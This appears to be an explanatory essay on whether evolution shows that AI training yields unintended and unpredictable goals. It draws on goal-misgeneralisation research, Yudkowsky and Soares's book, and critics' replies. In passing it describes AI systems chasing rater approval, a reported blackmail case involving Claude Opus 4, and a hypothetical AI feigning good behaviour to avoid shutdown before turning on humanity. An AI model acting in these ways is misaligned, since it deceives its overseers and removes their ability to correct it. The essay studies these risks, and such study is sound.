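# Why evolution suggests that AI goals will misgeneralise without saying how

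## Natural selection, drives and goals that generalise wrongly

The argument from evolution is used in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet the humans it produced want sugar, sex and status, and many use contraception. Some alignment researchers infer that AI systems, which also come out of a long process of variation and scoring, will end up with goals their developers did not intend. They add that nobody can predict which goals a system will acquire or what it will do to pursue them. Some critics think researchers can predict both fairly well. Others think evolution is the wrong model for AI training.

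### What selection favours

Organisms copy themselves imperfectly. Most random changes to a gene that have any effect are harmful, but a few increase the number of copies in the next generation, and those variants become more common. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992), an early statement of evolutionary psychology, describes this as a feedback system in which designs that cause more of their own reproduction replace those that cause less.

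Even a small reproductive advantage can make a gene variant common. Suppose one variant leaves 11 copies for every 10 that its rival leaves, and starts as one copy in a hundred. After 50 generations it makes up a little over half of the copies, and after 100 generations more than 99%. Chance also changes frequencies, so a useless variant can spread too. Selection does not shape features whose effect on reproduction is negligible.

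Counting an organism's own young misses part of the effect, because its relatives carry copies of the same genes. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, dealt with this by defining inclusive fitness. Start with the adult offspring an individual produces, and take away whatever its neighbours' help or harm contributed. Then add the effects that the individual has on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by the coefficient of relationship *r*. This coefficient is the expected share of genes that two relatives both inherited from a common ancestor: one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings, one eighth for cousins. In symbols:

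inclusive fitness = 1 + Σ *r* · δ*ᵣ*

The 1 is a baseline unit of reproduction, and δ*ᵣ* is the total change the individual causes in the reproduction of everyone related to it by *r*. The individual itself counts as *r* = 1. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its brother can raise three more, its inclusive fitness changes by −1 + ½ × 3 = +½, and a gene for that kind of help can spread.

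Hamilton expected species to evolve so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". Inclusive fitness is a measure that biologists compute, and its definition doesn't require the animal to know about it or want it. The measure also has limits as a description of populations. Hamilton proved that average inclusive fitness always rises in his model when individuals benefit others, but when they harm others, selection can overshoot and lower it.

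### Why animals have drives

Selection shaped animals' bodies and brains over many generations, and what an animal does at a given moment depends on those inherited mechanisms and its current situation. Tooby and Cosmides therefore call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". To explain why a woman salts her eggs, they ask what mechanism for liking salt humans have, and how it suited the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch when most human evolution took place. They see little use in asking how the salt increases her number of descendants.

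Reproducing successfully also takes much more than mating. Among many other things, a human has to get help from parents, learn a language, and read an antagonist's body language. Each task needs its own machinery. Where that machinery works through goals at all, Tooby and Cosmides expect narrow goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They also argue that a goal like "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computational system, though they cite biologists who hold somewhat contrary views.

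The case for separate drives does not need such a strong claim. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), a paper in economic theory, reaches a similar conclusion while allowing that a creature could want only descendants. In its model, such a creature would do best, provided it fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world. Real animals do not, so wanting other things helps them leave more descendants.

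In the model, an animal makes a single decision, to accept or reject an option such as food that is risky to get. It succeeds (lives long enough to reproduce) with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, so the best rule is to accept whenever *p* − *q* is above zero. But the animal has only noisy signals of *p* and *q*, and one all-purpose rule for turning signals into beliefs, so δ, its estimate of *p* − *q*, is often wrong. Let success be worth 1 to the animal and the act of eating be worth *y*, so that it accepts whenever *y* + δ > 0. If the animal processes its signals flawlessly, the best value of *y* is zero. In almost every other case the best *y* is not zero, and selection will tend to favour animals that like (or dislike) eating for its own sake.

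Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shaped likings instead of supplying better beliefs because likings are easy to adjust. Some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and those whose liking works out best leave more descendants, however complicated the route from carrots to health. Random mutation is far less likely to produce a brain with built-in knowledge of vitamin A. An individual also cannot learn the link between particular nutrients and healthy births by trial and error quickly enough to be useful.

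The model is deliberately crude, since no real animal uses one rule for every kind of evidence. But it explains a division of labour that other writers have noticed. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, says that evolutionary history established that food is good, while the individual knows where the food is. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a more everyday example, in which people inherit hunger and work out for themselves that they can open the fridge.

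A drive of this sort is a proxy, which accompanied success during selection but can stop doing so later. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that a drive should make up for the part of an action's value that the animal cannot work out for itself. An animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it, for example, needs no separate appetite for courtship.

Reinforcement learning research makes the same separation in software. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to collect more of it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues separate this reward from a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole lifetime. They search for the reward function whose agents achieve the highest average fitness across a range of environments. They think rewards can be linked more or less directly to evolutionary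 success, with no sharp line between direct and indirect links. Curiosity is linked less directly. Under certain conditions hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach somewhere new. Singh and colleagues think the evidence favours an inborn motive to explore over one learned by associating exploration with food.

### Sweetness, from the taste bud to the sweet shop

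The averaging over environments matters because a drive reliably promotes fitness only in conditions like those that selected it, which for a living species are its ancestral environment. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, discusses the taste for sugar, which evolved in that environment and persists in the present one.

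The cue is sugar on the tongue. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry, so the cue produces a reward, which makes the person want more of the same kind of food and leads them to seek out and eat sweet things. Fifty thousand years ago this led people towards calories, which were scarce and critical, and over thousands of generations those with the taste out-reproduced those without it. In rich countries calories are now plentiful, and bread lacks micronutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply, but the taste bud still responds to sugar in the same way. Overeating is too recent a problem for selection to have changed the sensor much.

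Yudkowsky adds that eating chocolate leads to weight gain, and then to fewer dates and less successful reproduction. He gives no measurements to support this, but the argument only requires that the taste no longer tracks what the body lacks. People with too many calories and too few micronutrients mostly don't begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. *Adaptation executors*, an entry on the LessWrong discussion forum, points out that they would if taste buds really aimed at fitness.

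The desire for sex follows the same pattern. It once led to children fairly reliably, but with contraception it often does not. Rational Animations, a video channel that covers AI safety, acknowledges that people also have children out of separate desires. Contraception left those desires in place.

### How developers train an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. Developers choose how to score the outputs. For a language model, the score may measure how well the network predicts the next word of a text or, later in training, reflect which of two answers human raters preferred. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from the rewards the agent receives for its actions.

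Gradient descent then improves the score in small steps. For each parameter, the training software calculates how much a tiny change would raise or lower the score on the current batch of examples. It moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that helps and repeats this on the next batch. With θ for the parameters, *s* for the score and η for the size of the step, each update is

θ ← θ + η ∇*s*(θ)

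(Engineers usually minimise an error instead of maximising a score, hence "descent".) After enough repetitions the network behaves in ways that score well. No step in the procedure writes a goal into the network, and the score normally depends only on the network's outputs, not on how it computes them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in general terms. Two different settings of a system's parameters can both do well on the training data and behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends partly on luck, such as the parameters' random starting values, and also on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The developers may see no difference until there is a distribution shift, meaning that the system encounters situations unlike those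 it was trained on.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent in a simulated 3D world. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that varied between episodes, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that too, steering skilfully past obstacles and accumulating penalties, although it could observe its past rewards and so had the information to notice the mistake.

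In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the training signal was correct. Shah and colleagues define this formally using two terms. A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, gets it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and they do not require the system to represent a goal internally or to have anything like a desire.

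The agent was merely incompetent when the researchers turned its view of the world upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a failure to generalise, but we can't attribute a goal to the behaviour. It also hurt the score less, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores about 0 or 1 in this game, while one that follows the anti-expert gets a heavily negative score.

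A badly specified reward is another separate problem, often called specification gaming. In this case the scoring rule itself favours behaviour the developers do not want, so a system can go wrong by learning exactly what the rule rewards. The sphere agent's rewards were all correct, but they fit more than one goal, because "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the other bot" led to much the same behaviour in training.

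Outside a controlled experiment, it can be hard to tell whether a model generalised wrongly or its training signal was faulty. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained mostly innocent questions, and it learned to be informative even when the answer could do harm. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so the signal may have been faulty because raters preferred answers like that one. Shah and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations.

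Features that never vary during an AI's training are like an animal's ancestral environment. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It could keep booking restaurants after she asks for video calls, and even try to persuade her to go. Rational Animations goes further and treats modern humans as an actual case of goal misgeneralisation. This stretches the definition somewhat, because evolution has no intentions, so fitness has to stand in for the intended goal.

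| | Natural selection | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the score | Copies of a gene in later generations | Behaviour on the training data |
| What changes in response | The frequencies of genes in a population | The parameters of a network |
| What comes out | Animals with many separate drives | A network that scores well and may pursue a proxy |
| What differs afterwards | Cheap sugar, contraception | New users, tasks and surroundings |

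The analogy between natural selection and AI training is inexact in places. For instance, genes build a brain that then does its own learning, while gradient descent adjusts the network directly.

Even where the match holds, it does not settle how much we can predict. Shah and colleagues say that, under their concept, training could produce either the intended goal or another one, but that the concept does not predict which. They hope a better understanding of inductive bias could change that. Samuelson and Swinkels provide slightly more basis for prediction in animals, because they tie drives to what ancestors could not work out for themselves. If drives are proxies, it remains an open question whether knowing the selection process would let us predict which proxies will fail, and how.

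## The case that failure is foreseeable and its form is not

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that knowing the selection process would not be enough to predict which proxies fail, or how. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains the best-known version of the argument from evolution. In its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", they argue that engineers should expect an AI to acquire goals other than the intended ones, but that the connection between training and what the AI ends up caring about would be "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not ...".

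So they are confident that a system will fail, but doubt that anyone can predict which unintended goal it will acquire or what it will do to pursue that goal.

### Ice cream and bear fat

The book's main illustration is a thought experiment about food. Alien scientists know that human taste buds evolved to reward energy-rich foods, such as fat and sugar. If they have studied evolution closely, they also know that the body needs salt. They try to predict what humans will eat once they can make almost anything. A sensible guess would be raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but humans stock their shops with ice cream.

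In an older version of the example, Yudkowsky mistakenly said that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does. A reader pointed out that ice cream is only about 20% sugar and 10% fat, while honey is 82% sugar and animal fat is close to pure fat. A mixture of 30% honey and 70% animal fat has more sugar, fat and salt than ice cream.

Yudkowsky conceded the point and thought that it improved the argument. If people simply liked the largest dose of each nutrient, honeyed fat would beat ice cream and the aliens could forecast human tastes by adding up ingredients. The actual preference also depends on things like whether the ice cream is frozen or melted, and nothing obvious about ancestral diets explains that. (People who have since tried the bear fat dish mostly liked it, so the example is better read as a claim about what humans choose to produce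 than about what they can enjoy.)

The aliens get quite a lot right, though their accuracy depends on how detailed a forecast they attempt. They correctly predict that humans want something fatty and sweet, but they fail to predict the particular food.

Other examples in the book are harder to forecast. The economist Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the argument with a list that also includes sucralose, sex with contraception, and peacocks' liking for giant colourful tails. Sucralose is an artificial sweetener that supplies almost no energy. Aliens who reasoned that humans seek energy would get even the class wrong. To predict sucralose, they would have to know that the drive responds to a signal from the tongue and guess that chemists would find another molecule that sets it off.

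The tails are hard to predict for a different reason. Aliens who knew the diet and predators of peafowl would have no reason to expect females to prefer heavy, conspicuous tails. One common explanation is that once many females prefer large tails, a female who picks a large-tailed mate tends to have sons that other females will pick too. The preference then helps to reinforce itself. An early accident could decide which ornament the species ends up with, and even a complete description of the birds' surroundings would not include that accident.

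### From what developers intend to what they train for

AI developers turn an intention into a training signal. Training then produces preferences, and a more capable system later acts on those preferences in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares think each of these three steps makes the outcome harder to predict.

Developers cannot directly score whether an answer is helpful, so they use something they can measure, such as a human rater's approval. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such data does not clearly separate "do what's genuinely helpful" from "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". When a rater approves of a convincing but wrong answer, the data favours the second goal over the first. The developers may not know how often this happens, or on which subjects.

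This link adds the least uncertainty of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that current AIs are learning to chase approval, and that theorists had predicted this for decades. If so, theorists foresaw the form of the failure, at least in the general kind of thing AIs would want. We can learn little about this link from evolution, because natural selection has no intention that a signal could misstate. Moreover, failures that come from a faulty signal are specification gaming, not goal misgeneralisation.

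### From the training signal to the preferences that form

Even a correct training signal doesn't determine which preferences an AI develops. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint its owner's barn red. It may like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours. Most likely it has many such preferences at once. Any of these would lead it to paint the barn, so the owner learns little about its preferences by watching it.

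AI companies have the same problem with a friendly chatbot. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose odder drives happen to line up with helpfulness under typical conditions. The two behave alike in ordinary use, so only unusual cases could tell them apart. They find those cases worrying, and one of their examples is blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

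Yudkowsky and Soares use humans as their main evidence that a simple criterion can produce preferences for other things. Sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, but few rushed to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran a light-hearted online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers to put one of the respondent's chromosomes into each of a million children born next year, for one dollar. About 51% of the more than 1,500 respondents accepted. The share fell to 30% when the price was $10,000.

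They equate the offer with 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. A child inherits only 23 from each parent, so about 43,000 would be a better figure, and the larger number makes the refusals more striking. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers and some may have distrusted the superbeing. Still, it suggests that many people don't want to spread their genes for its own sake. It doesn't show whether an observer could have guessed what they want instead.

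In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing how human values arose would not settle what an AI will value, because gradient descent differs from natural selection. Selection had to shape the whole brain through a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, and this limit strongly favoured simple solutions. For example, our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and genes that build people who really care about their friends were a simpler way to get that result than genes that specify every situation in which faking it is safe.

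Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters, enough to store enormous numbers of separate conversational patterns, so there is less need for the shortcut of real friendship. A language model can learn to predict what a loyal friend would write without becoming loyal, much as it can predict what a drunk person would write without being drunk. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a training environment just like the one humans evolved in would not give an AI human values.

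That conclusion weakens their wider case. It gives a reason to expect that AI goals will be unlike human ones, but the more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the less evidence the human example provides about AI. The analogy then supports only the fairly limited claim that a process scoring only outward behaviour can leave many possible preferences in place.

### From preferences to what a more capable AI does

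What a system does also depends on its abilities and its options. In the barn-painting discussion, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chatbot's friendly behaviour as the point where many internal mechanisms, pushing in different directions, currently balance. A smarter system, or one that could control more of its own inputs, might balance at a quite different point, and quirks that are now rare could become prominent. They compare this with modern diets and entertainment, which are very different from anything our ancestors had.

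The change in conditions is also systematic, because a more powerful system has more options, and some of the new ones will usually satisfy its preferences better than the old ones did. Our ancestors could satisfy a taste for sweetness with fruit or honey, and people with a chemical industry can also use sucralose.

In *A lot of people want kids. So aren't humans "aligned" with natural selection after all?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a medical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, makes the person immune to every illness and greatly extends their healthy life, with no harmful side effects. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that it would eventually become ubiquitous. The parents' genes would then disappear.

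A parent who wants healthy children and a parent who wants to pass on DNA behave in much the same way until such a treatment exists. An observer could study both for a lifetime and still not know which would accept the treatment. The third link therefore adds uncertainty at the most demanding level of detail, which is what a system chooses when almost anything is possible.

However, the treatment example is also some evidence against unpredictability. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast the parents' choice with some confidence, decades or more before anyone could face it, because they know from human experience what parents care about. If engineers knew an AI's preferences that well, they might be able to forecast some of its choices too. Much of the difficulty in the third link may therefore come from not knowing the preferences.

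Uncertainty compounds across the links. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a 30% chance of preserving what the developers intended and a 7% chance of departing from it in each of ten ways. The chance that all three links preserve the intention is 0.3³, or 2.7%. A prediction that at least one link will depart from it is therefore right about 97% of the time, but a prediction of one particular departure at every link is right with probability 0.07³, or about once in 2,900 cases.

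Failure could therefore be foreseeable while its form is not, but this conclusion depends mostly on the invented numbers. If each link preserved the intention with 95% probability, the intention would survive all three about 86% of the time. If one departure were much more likely than the other nine, a forecaster could name it. The argument holds only if departures are likely and spread over many forms.

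### The earlier statement in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky argued much of this case three years before the book, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). The piece is a numbered list of his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) to be lethal.

In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI hard on an exact loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, does not create an internal representation of that function that the AI keeps pursuing in new environments. His evidence is that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, even though natural selection applied that very exact and simple criterion. He assumes the loss function is exactly right, so his argument doesn't depend on developers making mistakes in it.

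In point 15, Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness some time after the start of farming, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans. The divergence came when people acquired contraception and many other technologies very quickly compared with the pace of selection, while also becoming more self-reflective and more shaped by culture. He takes this as a warning that fast gains in ability can upset many of the conditions for good behaviour at about the same time. On this view, a long record of good behaviour gives limited reassurance.

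Soares gave a similar argument in the same year. He used the term "sharp left turn" for an event in which a system's abilities suddenly carry over to many new domains but the properties that had kept its behaviour acceptable do not.

"AGI Ruin" claims in point 16 only that the resulting goal will not reliably be the loss function, and neither of the two points rules out guessing what the goal will be. The 2025 book also makes the stronger claim that the preferences are too complicated to name beforehand. Someone could accept that humans don't pursue fitness and still think that an observer who understood human biology well would have predicted that they would pursue sweetness, sex and status.

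### The same drives with different consequences

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, defends the argument without assuming that humans acquired new goals at some point, which the contraception example can seem to imply. In his version, people still have the drives that selection favoured, and only the consequences of those drives have changed.

Gao applies this to a stock example from alignment writing, an AI that wants to make tiny metallic squiggles. In Gao's version, the AI wants squiggles from the start. This drive first leads it to make people happy, because they would otherwise turn it off. Once they can no longer turn it off, the same drive leads it to kill everyone and make squiggles. Critics sometimes take the example to mean instead that an AI that wants to make people happy could one day switch to wanting squiggles.

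He also explains how an old drive can suddenly lead to new behaviour. Some drives, such as the one behind blinking, determine an action almost completely, while others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave the individual to work out what to do. For nearly all of human history, nobody could do much to eradicate a disease. Then, within a very short time by evolutionary standards, people set up international bodies, manufactured vaccines and wiped out smallpox. They were acting on very old drives, though an outside observer might think humans had developed a new one to eradicate diseases.

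Gao's argument requires only that a system have some drives of this abstract kind, so that its actions can change a great deal when its circumstances change. Training need not have had one fixed objective.

The form of failure is much harder to foresee for the squiggle-maker than for the barn painter. The barn painter's possible preferences all have something to do with painting barns, so its owner could at least list the candidates. An AI that behaves well only to avoid being turned off could want practically anything, and its good behaviour would give no clue to what. But this case also assumes more, because the system has to understand that people can turn it off and plan around that. Human taste buds never did anything like this, so while the food examples support the idea that drives persist while their effects change, they don't directly support the idea that a system might behave well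 strategically.

### Weak and strong readings

Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk and human motivation, thinks that people who argue from evolution often conflate two claims. The weaker claim is that a goal learned in training may drift by an unknown amount when conditions change, so developers have no particular reason to expect the intended behaviour to continue. The stronger claim is that human evolution shows an AI will by default drift catastrophically far, until its behaviour barely resembles the intended goal. Sotala accepts the weaker claim and rejects the stronger one, partly because he thinks humans have mostly kept the goals that natural selection gave them.

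Taken by themselves, all the versions above support only the weak reading.

| Version | What happened with humans | What follows for AI |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin", point 16 | They do not explicitly pursue fitness | Training on a goal does not guarantee that the AI pursues it |
| "AGI Ruin", point 15 | The break with fitness came late and fast | Good behaviour can last a long time and then stop |
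| Gao | Old drives have new effects | An unintended drive can lie behind good behaviour |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, chapter 4 | Their favourite foods were hard to guess | Engineers may be unable to name the AI's goal |

None of these shows how far an AI's behaviour would depart from what was expected. Ice cream is a small departure from what the aliens expected and the DNA treatment would be a total one, and we can't tell from the argument as it stands which of them an AI's behaviour would resemble.

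Gao disagrees with Sotala about how much this matters. He thinks the weak reading is all the argument needs, because abstract drives can produce drastically different actions without drifting. Sotala replies that different actions need not be bad ones. People in the distant past hated disease too, so if someone told them about a powerful magic that destroyed diseases forever, they would probably cheer for the magicians. He thinks people would generally be happy with the result if an AI extended its drives to new circumstances the way humans extended theirs.

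That reassurance depends on which drives the AI starts with. Ancient people would approve of the end of smallpox because they shared the drives that led to it. Humans have no drive for metallic squiggles, so an AI that always kept such a drive would not be reassuring. The dispute is therefore about how closely the AI's original drives match human ones, and the weak reading doesn't settle that.

### From a different goal to a catastrophe

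The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a much stronger conclusion than the weak reading. As quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, the book's claim is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding. Soares attached a similar condition about methods and understanding on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He and Yudkowsky need further premises to get from strange goals to catastrophe, because they do not treat a strange goal as a catastrophe by definition. *Resources for Chapter 4* lists "What's so bad about AIs turning out to have strange preferences?" among the questions the chapter covers, separately from the question of what AIs will want.

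One claim is that developers will fail to find and fix the mismatch. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that if all the complications were visible early and had easy solutions, they would only be claiming that everyone dies if any *fool* builds it. They expect some complications to stay hidden until an AI has done a great deal of thinking and learning, revised its preferences after reflecting on them, or built other AIs. The chapter argues for this briefly, with examples, but offers very little support for the claim that the complications developers do find will be hard to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that humanity would get only one try with a system too powerful to correct. Hidden faults are by nature difficult to test for, an objection that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

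The argument also requires that a partly right goal would not be good enough. Humans seem to be a counterexample, because our species has grown to more than eight billion and made a great many copies of its genes while caring about other things. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in their discussion of people who want children, that the outcome for the genes will get worse, since each new technology gives people more of what they like with less reproduction. They expect that an AI that cared about friendliness the way humans care about fitness would eventually invent something that undermines friendliness as birth control undermines fitness. Even if some AIs cared about humans a tiny amount, the best result Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine is that the AIs take nearly all the resources in the universe for something pointless and perhaps keep a few people on a small preserve.

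This answer holds only if the AI has as wide a range of choices as future medicine would give the parents. If an AI had strange preferences but modest abilities, its developers could withdraw it as a faulty product. The catastrophe requires an AI that can carry out its plans against human opposition, and the examples of ice cream and contraception are not evidence that anyone will build one.

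## The case that the form can be foreseen with enough detail

Much of the case for unpredictable goals rests on the example of aliens who expected people to eat honeyed bear fat. Some readers think the aliens did poor research, and that "unpredictable" often just means nobody has studied the matter yet. They think an observer who studied human farming, digestion and disease, as well as taste buds, would have come fairly close to predicting ice cream.

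### A tasting of bear fat

In November 2025 a blogger served bear fat with honey and salt flakes at a gathering of writers. The aliens' recipe calls for raw fat, but the blogger used rendered fat from a company in Vermont to avoid parasites. About ten people tried it, and six filled in a survey that asked them to score the bear fat and ice cream out of 10.

Nobody gave the bear fat less than 7. Both foods averaged 8.5. Three people preferred the ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave each a 10.

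The blogger warned against reading much into the result. The tasters wanted to try an odd food and stayed to fill in a survey. Novelty may have raised their scores, and they rated ice cream from memory. Still, the result makes the aliens look less foolish, though the blogger accepted that shops sell ice cream, not this food.

### What more diligent aliens could work out

One commenter on the tasting argued that five minutes of effort would have ruled out bear fat. People mass-produce food that is easy to mass-produce, which means plants and domesticated herbivores. Bears are dangerous, hard to fence in and slow to breed. Another commenter added that each step up the food chain loses about nine-tenths of the energy, so animals that eat other animals are expensive to feed. Milk is also cheaper than body fat because the farmer doesn't have to kill the animal. The aliens should therefore have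 expected cream and plant sugar.

Evidence from digestion supports the same conclusion. A meal of pure rendered fat makes many people feel sick, whereas the fat in cream, which is dispersed in water, is easier to digest in large helpings. Someone else reported drinking 150 ml of olive oil many times with little trouble, so people may differ. The first commenter also thought that disgust at raw bear meat reflects the risk of parasites. People happily eat raw fish and, in Germany, raw pork when they trust the source.

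None of this predicts ice cream specifically. The commenter thought that cream and plant sugar might be trivial to predict, but that ice cream was harder. But ice cream is only one of several similar treats, including milkshakes, gelato and frozen yoghurt, so a forecast of "something sweet and creamy" would have been close to many popular products. Another reader suggested dropping the parts of the aliens' forecast that had no basis in human biology, such as the raw fat and the lack of protein. The forecast would then describe something like maple-glazed bacon, which also sells well.

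Even the coldness of ice cream, which puzzled Yudkowsky, may have an explanation. The reader who corrected his figures for sugar and fat speculated that humans evolved to reject food that tastes too sweet, as melted ice cream and lukewarm cola do. Cold dulls the sweetness, so people can eat the food without rejecting it and still enjoy the reward when the sugar reaches the blood. If this speculation is right, aliens who knew how temperature affects the human tongue might have been able to predict frozen desserts.

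### Hindsight, sales and the end of scarcity

Everyone in this debate already knew that people eat ice cream, and several commenters objected that explaining a known outcome is much easier than predicting a new one. Someone who knows the answer can pick out the few facts about bears and digestion that lead to it and ignore thousands of others that seemed just as relevant beforehand. One of the objectors asked the first commenter for an equivalent prediction about some feature of the evolved world that the first commenter didn't already know.

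The commenter did not supply one, and replied that the aliens had no reason to work only from ancestral conditions. They could see that people had domesticated wolves, and they could feed pure fat to a few humans and watch what happened. (The same commenter would rather rely on frequent feedback than on long-range forecasts.) The reply about the aliens is a fair answer to the charge that their task was impossible, but it changes the task, because Yudkowsky and Soares were asking what someone could infer from knowing how a creature was shaped, without experimenting on the finished creature.

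Another commenter thought that forecasting chocolate ice cream would require knowing about parasites, how mammals feed their young, and insect and human nervous systems, to guess that compounds like caffeine would exist and that people would enjoy them. The commenter doubted that anyone has comparable information about future AI systems.

Yudkowsky guessed that some of his admirers were so keen to prove him wrong that they had overrated the dish. He asked why, if a third of tasters really preferred it to ice cream, nobody was betting on its commercial success. Other participants answered that nobody could get a steady supply of autumn bear fat even for a food truck, and that most new food companies fail anyway. But the scarcity of bear fat can't be the whole explanation, because lard is cheap and common, and shops don't sell it with honey and salt either.

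Supply also raises a more awkward problem for the original argument. Suppose people do prefer honeyed bear fat, and eat ice cream only because cows are easier to farm. Then as humans became richer and more capable, their diet would move closer to the aliens' forecast, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent's choices to get harder to foresee as its options grow. The commenter who noticed this did not think it made the aliens right, because people who could engineer any food and alter their own taste buds would probably choose something stranger than either dish, perhaps simulated meals with no physical food.

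### Where the two sides agree

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the two sides are often talking about forecasts at different levels of detail.

| Level of detail | In the case of food | What a forecaster would need to know | Who thinks it foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class of thing wanted | Something sweet and fatty | What human taste buds respond to | Both sides |
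| The particular thing chosen from what is available | Ice cream | Farming, digestion, disease, texture, and some accidents of culture | The critics, in large part; Yudkowsky doubts it |
| The thing chosen when almost anything is possible | Unknown | How people would weigh all their desires against each other, and whether they would change those desires | Nobody has offered a forecast |

The agreement about the class holds only if the forecaster describes the class in the right terms. In the sucralose example, "sweet things" is a better forecast than "sources of energy".

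How much detail is enough depends on what the forecast is for. A dentist planning for a town's needs may only have to know that people will seek out sugar, whatever form it comes in. Someone deciding whether to give an agent control over most of the world's resources would need to know what the agent would choose with almost no constraints.

One reader took some comfort from how mild the human case is. People eat ice cream as well as berries, which is slightly odd, but they do not devote their lives to consuming as much sugar as they can survive. Another reader replied that we call ice cream normal because humans like it. The reply is right at least that a human's sense of what is bizarre cannot tell us how bizarre an AI's preferences would be.

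### Supernormal stimuli

Nobody can now make the forecast about food without already knowing the answer. Biologists can avoid this problem with other animals by building an object that a species has never met, predicting how it will respond, and then watching.

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, made such objects famous. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a study of a jellyfish whose glowing lures attract young fish, describes two of the classic experiments. Herring gull chicks responded more strongly to a false beak with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic one. Adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic, cube-shaped "egg" of the wrong colour.

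Biologists call an object of this kind a supernormal stimulus, because it triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural object does. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes how a preference could extend beyond anything in nature. If choosing something slightly exaggerated is often beneficial, and animals rarely meet anything exaggerated enough to harm them, selection will favour a simple preference for more. The researchers gave printed replica shells to a species of small fish that lives in empty snail shells. The most common pattern was an open-ended preference for the most exaggerated replicas on offer, whose features were three standard deviations above the natural average.

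Some preferences have a peak instead. The reader who corrected Yudkowsky's figures cited an experiment in which people liked ice cream best at about 15% sugar and 15% fat, which is much less of each than honeyed fat contains. So the aliens may have made a fairly specific mistake by treating the human taste for sugar and fat as open-ended when it has a peak, at least in this kind of food. They could not have worked out the shape of the preference just from knowing that sugar and fat were scarce, but they could have found it with a few taste tests.

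### Evolutionary traps

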